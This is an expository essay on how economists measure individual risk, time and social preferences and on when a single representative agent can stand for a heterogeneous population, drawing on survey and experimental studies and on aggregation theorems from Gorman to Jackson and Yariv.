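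A researcher can measure someone's attitude to risk by offering a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of a prize or nothing. If the person takes the gamble, the next sure payment is larger, and if they refuse it, the next is smaller. Five such questions have 32 possible sequences of answers, enough to find fairly closely the sure payment that the person values as much as the gamble.

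Suppose the prize is £100 and three people settle on £16, £25 and £36. If we assume they maximise expected CRRA utility, and ignore their other money, their values of θ are 0.62, 0.5 and 0.32, so they seem to have three different utility functions.

Similar questions measure patience by asking people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year. Someone who values £125 in a year the same as £100 today has a yearly discount factor of 0.8 if their utility is proportional to money. With square-root utility, the same answer implies a discount factor of 0.89, so a mistake about someone's utility function leads to a mistake about their patience. Even a very patient person may take the £100 if their rent is due tomorrow.

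Researchers measure social preferences by asking people to divide money with a stranger or to say how much of a windfall they would give to charity. Many surveys ask people to rate themselves, for example on how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. These questions require no arithmetic, but the ratings are hard to convert into a utility function.

### Lasting differences and random error

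People often answer the same question differently the second time. Richard (2022), in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes*, analysed an experiment in Moldova in which 139 people each made 70 choices between gambles. Five of the choices appeared twice, and people repeated their answer only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

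Errors like these can make people with identical preferences look different. Suppose everyone in a group has the same preferences and a 60 per cent chance of picking the safer of two options each time. After ten choices, about one person in six will have picked it eight times or more, and about one in six four times or fewer. A researcher who fitted a utility function to each person would classify some as cautious and others as gamblers, even though their preferences are the same. Richard calls this "spurious heterogeneity".

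Errors can also bias the results. According to *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, random choices look like a liking for risk in most risk-taking tasks. A person who guesses takes the gamble half the time, so they seem to like risk if most people take it less often.

To tell lasting differences between people from occasional mistakes, researchers usually fit a model to some of each person's choices and use it to predict the rest. Only the lasting differences will appear again in the remaining choices. If people's preferences differ, and the researcher has enough choices to measure how, a model with a separate utility function for each person should predict those choices better than a model with one function for everyone.

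### The Global Preference Survey

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured the preferences of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which have about 90 per cent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup asked the questions as part of its 2012 World Poll, using a representative sample of usually about 1,000 people in each country.

Twelve questions covered patience, risk taking, altruism, positive reciprocity (returning favours), negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment) and trust, which is at least partly a belief rather than a preference. The payments in the questions were hypothetical, and Falk and colleagues scaled them to each country's median household income. They had tested which questions best predicted behaviour in experiments with real money, and used the results to choose the questions and weight them. Choices between payments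 make up 71 per cent of the patience score and a self-rating makes up the rest, while the two count about equally for risk.

Differences between countries account for only about a tenth of the variation in preferences. The share is 13.5 per cent for patience, 12.3 for altruism, 12.0 for positive reciprocity, 9.0 for risk taking, 8.2 for trust and 7.0 for negative reciprocity. When the share is 10 per cent, two people from the same country typically differ 95 per cent as much as two people picked from the whole sample.

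Random error exaggerates the variation within countries, because errors largely cancel out in an average of 1,000 people but remain in each person's score. If the correlation between people's scores on two attempts were only 0.33, which Falk and colleagues consider very pessimistic, the countries' true share of the variation would be about three times the measured share, or roughly 40 per cent for patience. With a more typical correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, it would be about a quarter, so most of the variation is within countries in both cases.

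Average preferences differ between countries. People in the United States, Canada and Australia are on average 0.73 standard deviations more patient than the world mean, and people in sub-Saharan Africa are 0.34 standard deviations more willing to take risks. In 95 per cent of the countries, women are less willing than men to take risks.

Country, age, sex and self-rated skill at maths together explain between 11 and 17 per cent of the variation in the six measures. A shared function U(x, θ) in which θ consisted of these four characteristics would therefore miss most of the variation, though some of what it missed would be measurement error. Part of the link with maths may exist only because some people choose high numbers on any rating scale. People who rate their maths highly score higher on all six measures, including altruism and the desire to punish. The link is strongest for trust,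 which is measured by a single 11-point self-rating, and weakest for patience, which is measured mostly by choices.

The scores are related to how people behave. In almost every country, patient people are more likely to save, and people who are willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. But these correlations don't show what causes what. Someone with savings can more easily wait a year for £125, so having savings may lead people to give patient answers, just as patience may lead them to save. Stigler and Becker could accept all of these results and explain them by people's circumstances, but those circumstances would have to vary a great deal between people of the same country, age and sex.

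### Three ways of dividing money with a stranger

The survey places people on continuous scales. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, asked whether people's preferences could be described with a few types instead. They had 1,731 people in French- and German-speaking Switzerland divide points worth real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger.

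Each task offered seven ways to divide points between the person and a stranger. In one task, the first option gave the person 850 points and the stranger 550. Each further option cost the person about 33 points and gave the stranger about 67, so the middle option gave both of them 750. In other tasks, people could instead give up points to reduce the stranger's payment. These tasks help distinguish a dislike of inequality from ordinary generosity, because the two lead to the same choices unless people can make a richer person poorer.

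Fehr and colleagues then used an algorithm to group people by their choices in 12 tasks. It starts with everyone in one group and creates a new group whenever someone's choices are too far from the average of every existing group. It then recalculates the averages and repeats the process until nobody changes groups. The researchers set the maximum distance, but they don't specify in advance what kinds of behaviour the groups should represent.

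They applied it to four datasets. Two came from separate samples in 2017 and 2020, and two from a panel of 467 people who took part in both years. The same three groups appeared each time:

- Between 45 and 54 per cent of people were averse to inequality. They paid to help a stranger who had less and also paid to take money away from a stranger who had more.
- Between 30 and 42 per cent were altruistic, and paid to help but not to harm.
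- Between 10 and 24 per cent were mainly selfish.

Allowing a fourth group added very little. In three of the datasets the fourth group contained less than 2 per cent of people, and in the last, adding it just split the inequality-averse group in two. With only two groups, the algorithm put selfish people together with inequality-averse people in one dataset and with altruists in another.

One formula can describe all three types:

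V = own payment − a × (stranger's lead) − b × (own lead)

A person's lead is the number of points by which they are ahead, or zero if they are not ahead. In the task above, a person who moves from 850 points for themselves and 550 for the other person to 750 each loses 100 points and removes a lead of 300, so they will do it if b is more than one third. Selfish people have a and b near zero, while inequality-averse people have positive values of both. Altruists have a positive b, but their a is zero or negative, so they don't mind being behind.

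Everybody therefore shares one function U(x, θ), where θ is the pair (a, b) and takes only three values. Fehr and colleagues tested this claim by estimating a and b from the 12 tasks and predicting choices in new tasks, in which the same person was ahead whichever option the participant chose. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted exactly. Guessing would get about 14 per cent right.

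| Dataset | Representative agent | Three types | Separate function for each person | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 2017 | 65.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Panel, 2020 | 49.0 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 29.2 |
| Separate sample, 2017 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 28.9 |
| Separate sample, 2020 | 51.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 27.9 |

The three-type model clearly outperforms the representative-agent model, which uses one a and one b for the whole population. It also does about as well as a model with separate values for each person, with only six preference parameters instead of the 934 in the individual model of the panel. People of the same type may be nearly alike. But 12 choices may also be too few to measure how they differ, whereas pooling people partly cancels out random errors.

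The machine learning method, gradient-boosted trees, reproduced between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the choices on which Fehr and colleagues had trained it, but did badly on the new tasks. This was a hard test because the new tasks were unlike the old ones, and the method's only inputs were the end points of each task's options and a label for each person, whereas the formula already assumes that people care about who is ahead. The result shows that a good theory helps to predict unfamiliar choices, but provides little evidence about how well machine learning would predict familiar ones.

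### One utility function and many views of probability

The three people who valued an even chance of £100 at £16, £25 and £36 may differ in how they weight a 50 per cent chance rather than in their utility functions. Suppose they all have square-root utility, so that £100 has a utility of 10. If the first person gives the chance a weight of 0.4, the gamble has a value of 4, which is the utility of £16. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give valuations of £25 and £36.

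Economists call this probability weighting. In one standard version, rank-dependent utility, the value of a gamble that pays a high prize with probability p and otherwise a low prize is

w(p) × u(high prize) + (1 − w(p)) × u(low prize)

where w is the person's weighting function. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p.

The choices in the Global Preference Survey can't show whether people differ in their utilities or in how they weight probabilities, because every gamble in it is an even chance of a prize or nothing. Varying the probability wouldn't be enough to separate the two, because squaring a person's utilities and probability weights leaves all their choices the same as long as each gamble has one prize and otherwise pays nothing. The differences in risk taking that Falk and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a single utility function for everyone.

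The Moldovan experiment can separate them, because many of its gambles had two or three different prizes. The stakes were also high, since each participant had a one in three chance of playing one of their chosen gambles for real, and the top prize of 601 lei was about an average week's pay. Richard used a hierarchical Bayesian method, which assumes that everyone's parameters come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution and each person's parameters together. If a few odd choices make somebody look extreme, the method pulls that person's estimate towards the average.

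Richard held back about a fifth of the choices and tried to predict them. A model with separate utility and weighting functions for each person predicted 71 per cent correctly, and so did a model in which everyone had the same utility function. When everyone instead had the same weighting function, accuracy fell to 66 per cent, and a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction fell from 0.36 to 0.22. Expected utility, with a separate utility function for each person but no weighting, predicted 63 per cent correctly. The results were similar when Richard let the functions take almost any increasing shape. People differed mainly in how optimistic they were overall, meaning how much weight they gave to the better prizes.

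This is good evidence that modellers can use one utility function in experiments of this kind. Richard goes further and says that, by Ockham's razor, we should regard the shared function as true. But a model in which everyone's utility was proportional to money also predicted 70 per cent of the choices. If the curve of the utility function hardly affects the predictions, differences between people's curves will be very hard to detect.

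Richard also argues that no model could do much better, because people repeated their own answers only 70 per cent of the time. But the true limit may be higher. A person who randomly departs from their usual answer 18 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice about 70 per cent of the time, yet someone who knew their usual answers could predict 82 per cent of their responses. The limit is as low as 70 per cent only if people guess blindly on some questions and always give their usual answer on the others. So the model may have missed real differences between people. The participants were mostly students at one university, with an average age of 22, and Richard notes that utility functions may vary more in the general population.

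Even if the result holds everywhere, it does little to support the assumption that everyone has the same objective. Two people with the same u and different w will rank gambles differently, so they may not choose the same pension. If probability weighting is a mistake, perhaps they ought to choose the same one, but Richard points out that not all economists think it is.

Other evidence suggests that weighting matters more than the shape of the utility function. *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) found that people become more averse to proportional risks as the possible gains grow, which CRRA utility rules out. The change came mainly from a majority of people who gave less weight to the chance of a gain when the gain was large, and the curve of the value function could not explain it. This also complicates Richard's model, in which the weights depend on the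 probabilities and the ranking of the prizes but not on their size.

### Learning by trial and error in 11 countries

In all of these experiments, people read a description of their options. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024) compared such choices with choices people learn to make from experience. They tested 561 people, about 50 each in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States.

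The participants first learned about eight symbols, shown in four fixed pairs. In two of the pairs, each symbol gave either 10 points or nothing, and in the other two, either 1 point or nothing. The better symbol in each pair gave points 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. After each choice, participants saw the results for both symbols. The experimenters then rearranged the pairs and stopped showing the results.

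In the most revealing new pair, one symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, averaging 2.5, and the other gave 1 point three quarters of the time, averaging 0.75. The first was worth more than three times as much, but it had been the worse symbol in its original pair, while the second had been the better one in its own. People chose the first only 33 per cent of the time, and less than half the time in every country. They seem to have learned how good each symbol was compared with its original partner, and then relied on that in the new pair.

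When the same participants read a description of the same two gambles, they chose the one with the higher average about 60 per cent of the time. Here the countries differed: Anllo and colleagues estimated the factor by which people scaled down the 10-point prize, and the median ranged from 0.28 in Chile to 0.62 in Israel. A person at the Chilean median would value a quarter chance of 10 points at 0.7 points and prefer 1 point for certain, while a person at the Israeli median would value it at 1.55 points and gamble.

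The contrast between the two tasks is less sharp than it first appears. If countries did not really differ, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance 0.4 per cent of the time for described gambles and 6.6 per cent of the time for learned values. The second figure does not prove that learned values are the same across countries, although formal model comparisons did favour the model without a country effect. The countries also differed in how accurately people learned the original pairs.

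More importantly, the experiment compared country averages. In the Global Preference Survey, about nine tenths of the variation is within countries, and two countries can have the same average even if their citizens differ widely. People in the 11 countries appear to learn values in the same way, which in this experiment led them to choose options that earned fewer points. That is some support for using the same learning rule for everyone in a model, but it isn't evidence that people want the same things. A researcher who inferred people's utility from these choices would conclude that they prefer fewer points.

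### Stability, tasks and measurement error

Preferences must be stable over time to explain behaviour over a lifetime. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people assessed more than once. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for self-ratings of willingness to take risks and 0.60 for reports of risky activities such as drinking. For behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries it was only 0.25, which means that about three quarters of the measured differences between people were random error.

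The measures that come closest to the economic definition of a preference are therefore the least reliable. A reliable measure may capture something other than utility. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, but smokers may keep smoking because they smoked in the past, which is how Stigler and Becker explained addiction without assuming that tastes differ. People's incomes and jobs also last for years, and could keep their answers stable even if everyone had the same utility function.

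Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures agree poorly about who takes risks. Some of this disagreement is measurement error. Even if a self-rating and a lottery task measured exactly the same trait, reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would limit the correlation between them to 0.39. But Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that the measures all capture the same thing, and someone may well take risks with money but not on a motorcycle. In that case, a parameter such as θ, estimated from lotteries, is a poor guide to how the same people would behave in other parts of life.

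For social preferences, Fehr and colleagues found that the sizes of the three groups changed little over three years. Individuals may still have changed type, because people who leave a group can be replaced by others. The panel followed the same 467 people, and the selfish group grew from 10 to 16 per cent of them, so at least 29 must have changed type or answered carelessly in one of the years.

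Measurement error makes people look more different than they are, but it also makes real differences harder to prove. In the earlier example, everybody picked the safer option 60 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that half the group picks it 55 per cent of the time and the other half 65 per cent. If we have seen only ten choices from each person, we will still predict their future choices better by assuming that everyone is at 60 per cent than by using each person's own record. Individual records predict better only after about 95 choices per person. Fehr and colleagues had 12 choices per person, and Richard had fewer than 60 after holding some back, so a simple shared model could have done well in either study even if people's preferences differed somewhat.

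## When one representative agent can stand for many people

Fehr and colleagues predicted people's choices much better with three types than with one representative agent. But many economists only want to know totals, such as how much a country will save or how many hours it will work, and one invented household may be enough for that. Whether it is depends on what happens when we add up people's demands or their utilities.

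### Gorman's condition

In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when a population's total demand depends only on prices and total income, and not on who has the income. If Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) is what person i buys at prices p with income yᵢ, there has to be a single demand function D such that

D(p, y₁ + y₂ + …) = D₁(p, y₁) + D₂(p, y₂) + …

for every way of dividing the income.

The condition this places on people is easiest to see with Engel curves, which plot a person's spending on a good against income at fixed prices. Suppose we take £1 from Ada and give it to Ben. Total income hasn't changed, so total demand mustn't change either. Ben must therefore spend the pound on exactly what Ada gives up, which means their Engel curves must have the same slope. This must hold whether Ada is rich or poor, so the slope can't depend on income. For each good, everyone's Engel curves must be parallel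 straight lines.

If Ada spends 30 per cent of her income on food and Ben spends 50 per cent, moving £100 from Ada to Ben raises total spending on food by £20. The total can change even if people have the same utility function. Suppose two people each spend the first £100 of their weekly income on food and half of anything above that. Moving £20 from someone with £200 to someone with £60 cuts the first person's food spending by £10 and raises the second's by £20. People don't need identical tastes for the total to stay the same. Suppose Ada first buys £30 of medicine, Ben buys none, and each spends 40 per cent of what is left on food. Their Engel curves for food are then parallel, so small transfers between them leave the total unchanged.

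If the condition must hold at every income, however low, it leaves very little room for such differences. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) summarise Gorman's later work as showing that preferences must essentially be either quasi-linear, so that people spend all their extra income on one particular good, or identical and homothetic. People with homothetic preferences buy twice as much of everything when their income doubles.

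The two cake eaters met Gorman's condition because each ate 19 per cent of their remaining slice every day. If Ben's discount factor were 0.5, he would eat 75 per cent of his slice on the first day. Together they would eat 47 per cent of the cake that day if they had split it equally, but 30 per cent if Ada had four fifths of it.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev think Gorman's representative "almost never exists" (*The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, 2024). According to *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025), economists still commonly assume one when they estimate demand from sales data, even though its parameters may not correspond to actual shoppers' preferences.

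### How badly total demand can behave

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that we can infer little about total demand from the fact that each person maximises utility. They considered people who own some goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they already have. The sum of everyone's excess demands keeps three properties of individual excess demand. It changes without jumps as prices change, it depends only on relative prices, and its value at current prices is zero because people spend exactly what they can afford.

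The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that total excess demand need not have any other property. For any pattern of total excess demand with these three properties, there is a population of textbook consumers who would produce it, at least while every price stays above an arbitrarily small minimum.

A textbook consumer who chooses x when they could afford y won't choose y on another day when they could afford x, but the combined choices of a group of such consumers may break this rule. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, uses the Condorcet paradox to show how consistent people can look inconsistent when their choices are combined. Suppose one person ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and a third z above x above y. Two thirds of them choose x over y and two thirds choose y over z, but only one third choose x over z. A researcher who treated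 these percentages as one person's behaviour would conclude that the person was confused. The paper therefore develops tests that allow the data to come from several different people.

In an economy with many consumers, supply may equal demand at several sets of prices, and after a disturbance the economy may not return to any of them. An economy with one textbook consumer doesn't have these problems. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) argues that representative agents are popular mainly because macroeconomists want a stable economy with a single equilibrium, and assuming a single consumer gives them one.

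Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income, total demand can still follow any pattern with the three properties. So giving everyone the same own-payoff utility doesn't guarantee that a representative agent exists. Mantel showed that homothetic preferences don't guarantee it either if they differ between people. *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) uses this result to build economies from consumers with different homothetic preferences, and notes that a single representative could have replaced the consumers if those preferences had been identical.

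The theorem has limits at very low prices. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (Castro and Gothen, 2025) proves that as the price of one good falls towards zero, total excess demand for it grows without limit, while excess demand for the others stays bounded. The paper also shows that infinitely many equilibria are exceptional in broad classes of economies, though an economy with finitely many can still have more than one.

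### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Instead of adding up demands, we can try to add up utilities. John Harsanyi, who also tried to compare people's well-being through extended preferences, proved the central result in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group's own preferences also satisfy expected utility theory, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant:

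U(x) = λ₁u₁(x) + λ₂u₂(x) + … + μ

*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) uses a version in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if we also require the group to be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility then depends only on the list of its members' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each member's expected utility is the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and the group's expected utility must be the average of its own two utilities. So averaging two lists of members' utilities always averages the corresponding group utilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

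The theorem does not determine the weights. The equal split of Ada and Ben's cake maximises one group utility that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and the split that gives Ada 80 per cent maximises another.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes the long debate over what the theorem means for ethics. Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out that Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences between gambles and need not measure how well off anybody is. Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum ignores whether the way we choose is fair. If an indivisible prize is worth 1 to Ada and 1 to Ben, giving it to Ada yields a total of 1 and tossing a coin yields an expected total of 1. The group should therefore be indifferent, but many people would rather toss the coin.

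The premises are also stronger than they look. Everyone in Harsanyi's group has to agree on the probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) allows each person to have several probability distributions in mind, and shows that if no distribution is among the most plausible for everybody, a planner has to disregard some people's preferences, even if their beliefs are very similar. The students in Richard's Moldovan experiment don't satisfy the theorem's first premise, because their choices fitted probability weighting much better than expected utility.

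### Why the average person belongs to a different family

A weighted sum of utilities may not look like any group member's utility. Macroeconomists usually choose a family of functions V(x; a), where a is a parameter such as risk aversion, and give the representative agent one value of a. They hope that a single value can represent the group even when people have different values of a. Jackson and Yariv asked which families make this possible.

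They begin with a good that everyone shares, such as a public park or a household's joint income. Take two people with equal weights and CRRA utility, (x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a), where a is the parameter we have been calling θ. One has a = 0.2 and the other a = 0.8. Jackson and Yariv show that the relative risk aversion of the group is

(λ₁a₁x^(−a₁) + λ₂a₂x^(−a₂)) / (λ₁x^(−a₁) + λ₂x^(−a₂))

This is an average of the two parameters in which each counts in proportion to that person's weighted marginal utility.

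| Shared amount x | Marginal utility, a = 0.2 | Marginal utility, a = 0.8 | Group's relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.51 | 39.81 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The cautious person has far more at stake when there is little to share and so dominates the group's decisions, while the bolder person dominates when there is a lot. The group would value an even chance of 0.01 or 0.04 at about 85 per cent of its average, close to the cautious person's 84 per cent. It would value an even chance of 100 or 400 at about 96 per cent of its average, as the bolder person would. Both members have constant relative risk aversion but the group doesn't, so no single value of a can describe it. A researcher who averaged the two parameters and used 0.5 would be right only at x = 1. That point depends on how we scale the two utility functions, but the group's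 risk aversion would fall as x grew with any positive weights.

For shared goods, Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative from the same family exists for every mixture of people only if

V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x)

where h always rises or always falls with a. (They assume that a lies between 0 and 1, that V changes continuously with it, and that for at least one x the utility always rises or always falls with a.) The parameter may change how much a person cares about f, but not the shape of f. Suppose a town is choosing the size of a park and everybody's utility is a × √(size) − tax. If half the residents have a = 0.2 and half have a = 0.6, the average of their utilities is 0.4 × √(size) − tax, which is the utility of a person with a = 0.4. The CRRA family fails because changing a bends the curve.

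The condition is stricter when each person has a private allocation xᵢ. The representative then receives the average allocation, and we need

λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + λ₂V(x₂; a₂) + … = V(λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …; ā)

for every possible set of allocations, where ā is the representative's parameter. Jackson and Yariv prove that this requires

V(x; a) = c·x + h(a)

so utility must be proportional to consumption, apart from a constant that may differ between people. When x is a list of several goods, c·x means a fixed number of units of utility for each unit of each good.

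We can see why by giving Ada slightly more. The left side rises by her weight times her marginal utility, and the right side by her weight times the representative's marginal utility, so the two marginal utilities must be equal. If we then give more only to Ben, the representative's average allocation grows but Ada's marginal utility doesn't change, so the representative's can't change either. Marginal utility must therefore be the same at every level of consumption, which excludes CRRA utility with any risk aversion.

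The private condition fails even for people with identical preferences. Ada and Ben's average utility depends on how they divide the cake, even though their average slice is always half a cake.

Yet a representative eater predicts their total consumption exactly. This would hold even if Ben had logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.81, since he too would eat 19 per cent of his slice each day. Jackson and Yariv conclude that using a representative from the same family as a mixed population gives inaccurate estimates of both behaviour and welfare. Their theorem supports the conclusion about welfare if welfare means the weighted average of people's utilities. It does not establish the conclusion about behaviour, because a population can behave like one agent without satisfying their equation.

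### Complete markets and fixed shares

Kirman thought the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". One of his four objections is that even if each person maximises utility, we have no plausible reason to treat the group as if it also maximised something. A single agent also has nobody to trade with, so a model with only one agent can't explain why people buy and sell shares.

One reply is to assume complete markets, in which people can insure against every possible event, including losing their jobs. If they also have the same discount factor and agree on the probabilities, they will trade until the ratio of any two people's marginal utilities is the same in every period and every event. If an extra pound were worth twice as much to Ada as to Ben in a good year, but three times as much in a recession, both could gain if Ben insured Ada against recessions.

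Takashi Negishi had shown that such a market gives the same result as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with a fixed weight for each person. In 1982 George Constantinides split the planner's problem into two steps, which Maliar and Maliar (2005), in *An Analytical Construction of Constantinides' Social Utility Function*, set out. The planner first finds the best way of dividing each possible total X among the population:

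V(X) = the largest possible value of λ₁u₁(x₁) + λ₂u₂(x₂) + …, where x₁ + x₂ + … = X

The planner then decides how much to consume in each period, using V as if it were one person's utility function. For Ada and Ben, with weights of 2 and 1, the first step gives Ada 80 per cent and makes V(X) equal to 2.24√X. Other weights would change only the 2.24 in V, which doesn't affect the planner's choice of totals. This is why one eater with square-root utility could stand for them both. Jackson and Yariv's equation doesn't rule this out, because they consider every division of each total, whereas Constantinides considers only the best one.

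In general, though, V depends on the weights and therefore on who is rich. In one of Maliar and Maliar's examples, everybody's utility function raises different goods to different powers. Suppose two people each have the utility √food + clothing^0.8. With equal weights, the representative's utility is 1.41√food + 1.15 × clothing^0.8. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, it is 1.65√food + 1.60 × clothing^0.8. The representative now cares less about food relative to clothing, although neither person's tastes have changed. Maliar and Maliar also stress that Constantinides chose the weights to reproduce the existing distribution of wealth, which need not be fair.

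A representative can also exist without complete markets if people's shares of total income are fixed. Edmund Eisenberg proved in 1961 that total demand then matches the demand of one consumer, as long as everyone has homothetic preferences, which may differ between people. If Ada spends 30 per cent of her income on food, Ben spends 50 per cent of his, and Ada always has three quarters of their joint income, together they always spend 35 per cent on food. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev build on this result using each person's expenditure function, the cost of one unit of utility at given prices. They show that the logarithm of the representative's expenditure function is the average of the logarithms of individuals' expenditure functions, weighted by income.

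They accept that this representative changes when the distribution of income does, which Gorman didn't allow. Kirman knew of the fixed-share case and thought it too special to help. People earn their incomes by selling labour and other things, so a change in prices usually alters their shares of total income.

He was more hopeful about populations whose members differ greatly. If everyone switches from buses to cars at the same fare, total demand jumps at that fare, but if people switch at many different fares, it changes smoothly. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income bracket contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls as its price rises, even if some individuals' demand does not. Jean-Michel Grandmont got similar results from a wide enough spread of preferences, and in one example he needed to assume only that people keep within their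 budgets. Total demand may therefore be orderly because people are so different, so its orderliness is no reason to think that they share a utility function.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

A representative agent's preferences may be a poor guide to what is good for the population, even if the agent always buys exactly what the population buys. Kirman bases this objection on an example that Michael Jerison published in 1984, in which the representative agent prefers one situation to another and every person it represents has the opposite preference.

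*Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) gives a later and more dramatic example. Two people with equal incomes buy two goods, and the price of one good doubles. Each person would need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but their representative would need only 12 per cent more. If both incomes rose by 50 per cent when the price doubled, the representative would be better off, but both people would be worse off.

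This is possible because the representative's preferences come only from total purchases. When a price rises by a penny, a buyer needs roughly a penny of compensation for each unit they buy. To find the representative's compensation for a large rise, we add up many such small steps, using the average amount that people buy at each step. Jerison's two people need the same compensation when the price has doubled, but slightly different amounts on the way there. When the price has risen by half, one needs 38.7 per cent more income and the other 37.5 per cent, so paying both the average leaves one of them slightly worse off. Jerison gave them both unusual tastes, so that anyone who falls even a little below their original utility buys much less of the good. The average amount bought therefore drops, the next payment is too small, and both soon fall below their original utility.

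Jerison's own work also provides the best reply. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than half a per cent of total income would make the representative agree with everyone else. In a later version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (2006) found that large and robust disagreements require a Giffen good, which the representative buys more of when its price rises. Economists rarely find such goods. If the representative spends a constant fraction of income on each of two goods and one price doubles, the compensation the representative needs differs by at most about 6 per cent from what the people need. In two examples where consumption growth rises from 3 to 6 per cent a year, using the kind of utility function that macroeconomists use, the difference was at most 3.4 per cent.

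These small numbers apply only to a representative who matches total demand exactly, and errors in predicting demand could make the disagreement larger. They also concern cases in which everybody agrees, whereas most policies help some people and hurt others. The representative may then favour a policy that there is no good reason to call an improvement. Jerison's *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (2023) shows that a representative can exist even when the distribution of income isn't the best one by any standard of social welfare. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev find a different bias. In their setting, many populations could produce the same total demand, and the representative's utility gives the lowest estimate of how much they gain from a price change.

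### The strange tastes of a stand-in household

Kirman objects that any test of a representative-agent model tests two assumptions at once. If the model fails to fit the data, the theory of how people behave may be wrong, or it may be wrong to treat them as one person. For example, economists had puzzled over why total consumption in the United States was much smoother than the theory predicted for a single consumer with the country's labour income. Richard Clarida showed that total consumption can be smooth when people all follow the theory and differ only in age.

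In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy*, An, Chang and Kim (2009) took American data on consumption, wages, interest rates and hours worked from 1964 to 2003 and asked what utility function would lead a single household to choose the observed consumption and hours. Their household has CRRA utility from consumption and dislikes work. One parameter, which should be positive, sets how quickly an extra hour becomes more unpleasant as the household works longer.

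The household that fitted the data had very odd tastes. Using the condition that links hours, wages and consumption in the same quarter, An and colleagues estimated the work parameter at −0.57 (standard error 0.20). Such a household minds each extra hour less the longer it works, and it would often work longer when wages were low. With all their conditions together, they estimated θ at −0.05, which means each extra unit of consumption brings more pleasure than the last, although this estimate was less than two standard errors from zero. The results looked a little more sensible when An and colleagues left services out of consumption, but the work parameter was still unstable.

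An and colleagues then simulated an economy in which they knew everyone's preferences. Every household had θ = 1 and a work parameter of 2.5. The households differed in how productive they were from one quarter to the next, could borrow only a limited amount, and couldn't insure against a fall in their earnings. Each could work a fixed number of hours or not work. The researchers added up the households' choices and estimated the preferences of a single household from the totals, as they had with the American data. In simulated samples of 160 quarters, the average estimate of the work parameter was between −0.16 and 0.00, depending on the equations they used. In samples four times as long, a statistical test rejected the single-household model 98 times out of 100.

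So the odd tastes can appear even if everyone has the same ordinary utility function. People in this economy can't respond to a small wage rise by working ten minutes longer. Total hours change when some of them take or leave a job, and the size of the change depends on how many are nearly indifferent between working and not working. That number reflects the distribution of wealth and productivity, and it is a poor measure of how much anyone dislikes an extra hour of work.

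The same simulations also support the use of representative agents. When An and colleagues let households choose their hours freely but still limited borrowing and insurance, the estimates came fairly close to the true preferences. When they instead restored complete markets and kept the fixed hours, the totals again fitted a single decision-maker, in this case a planner who weights everybody's utility equally. Neither complication did much harm alone, so a representative agent can work well even if people don't meet Gorman's condition exactly. But it is hard to know in advance which combinations of complications will ruin the approximation.

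### Predicting totals without describing anyone

A modeller can answer many of these criticisms by using the representative agent only to predict totals, and drawing no conclusions from its preferences about anybody's tastes or welfare. Arthur Lewbel, whom Kirman quotes, called the representative consumer "a purely mathematical result" that "need not have economic content". As Jerison notes, data on total purchases rarely violate the rules of consistent choice, so the purchases often look as if one consumer had made them. Lewbel also expected economists to keep using the device because it greatly simplifies their work, although he thought most of its uses in macroeconomics were illegitimate. Kirman compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

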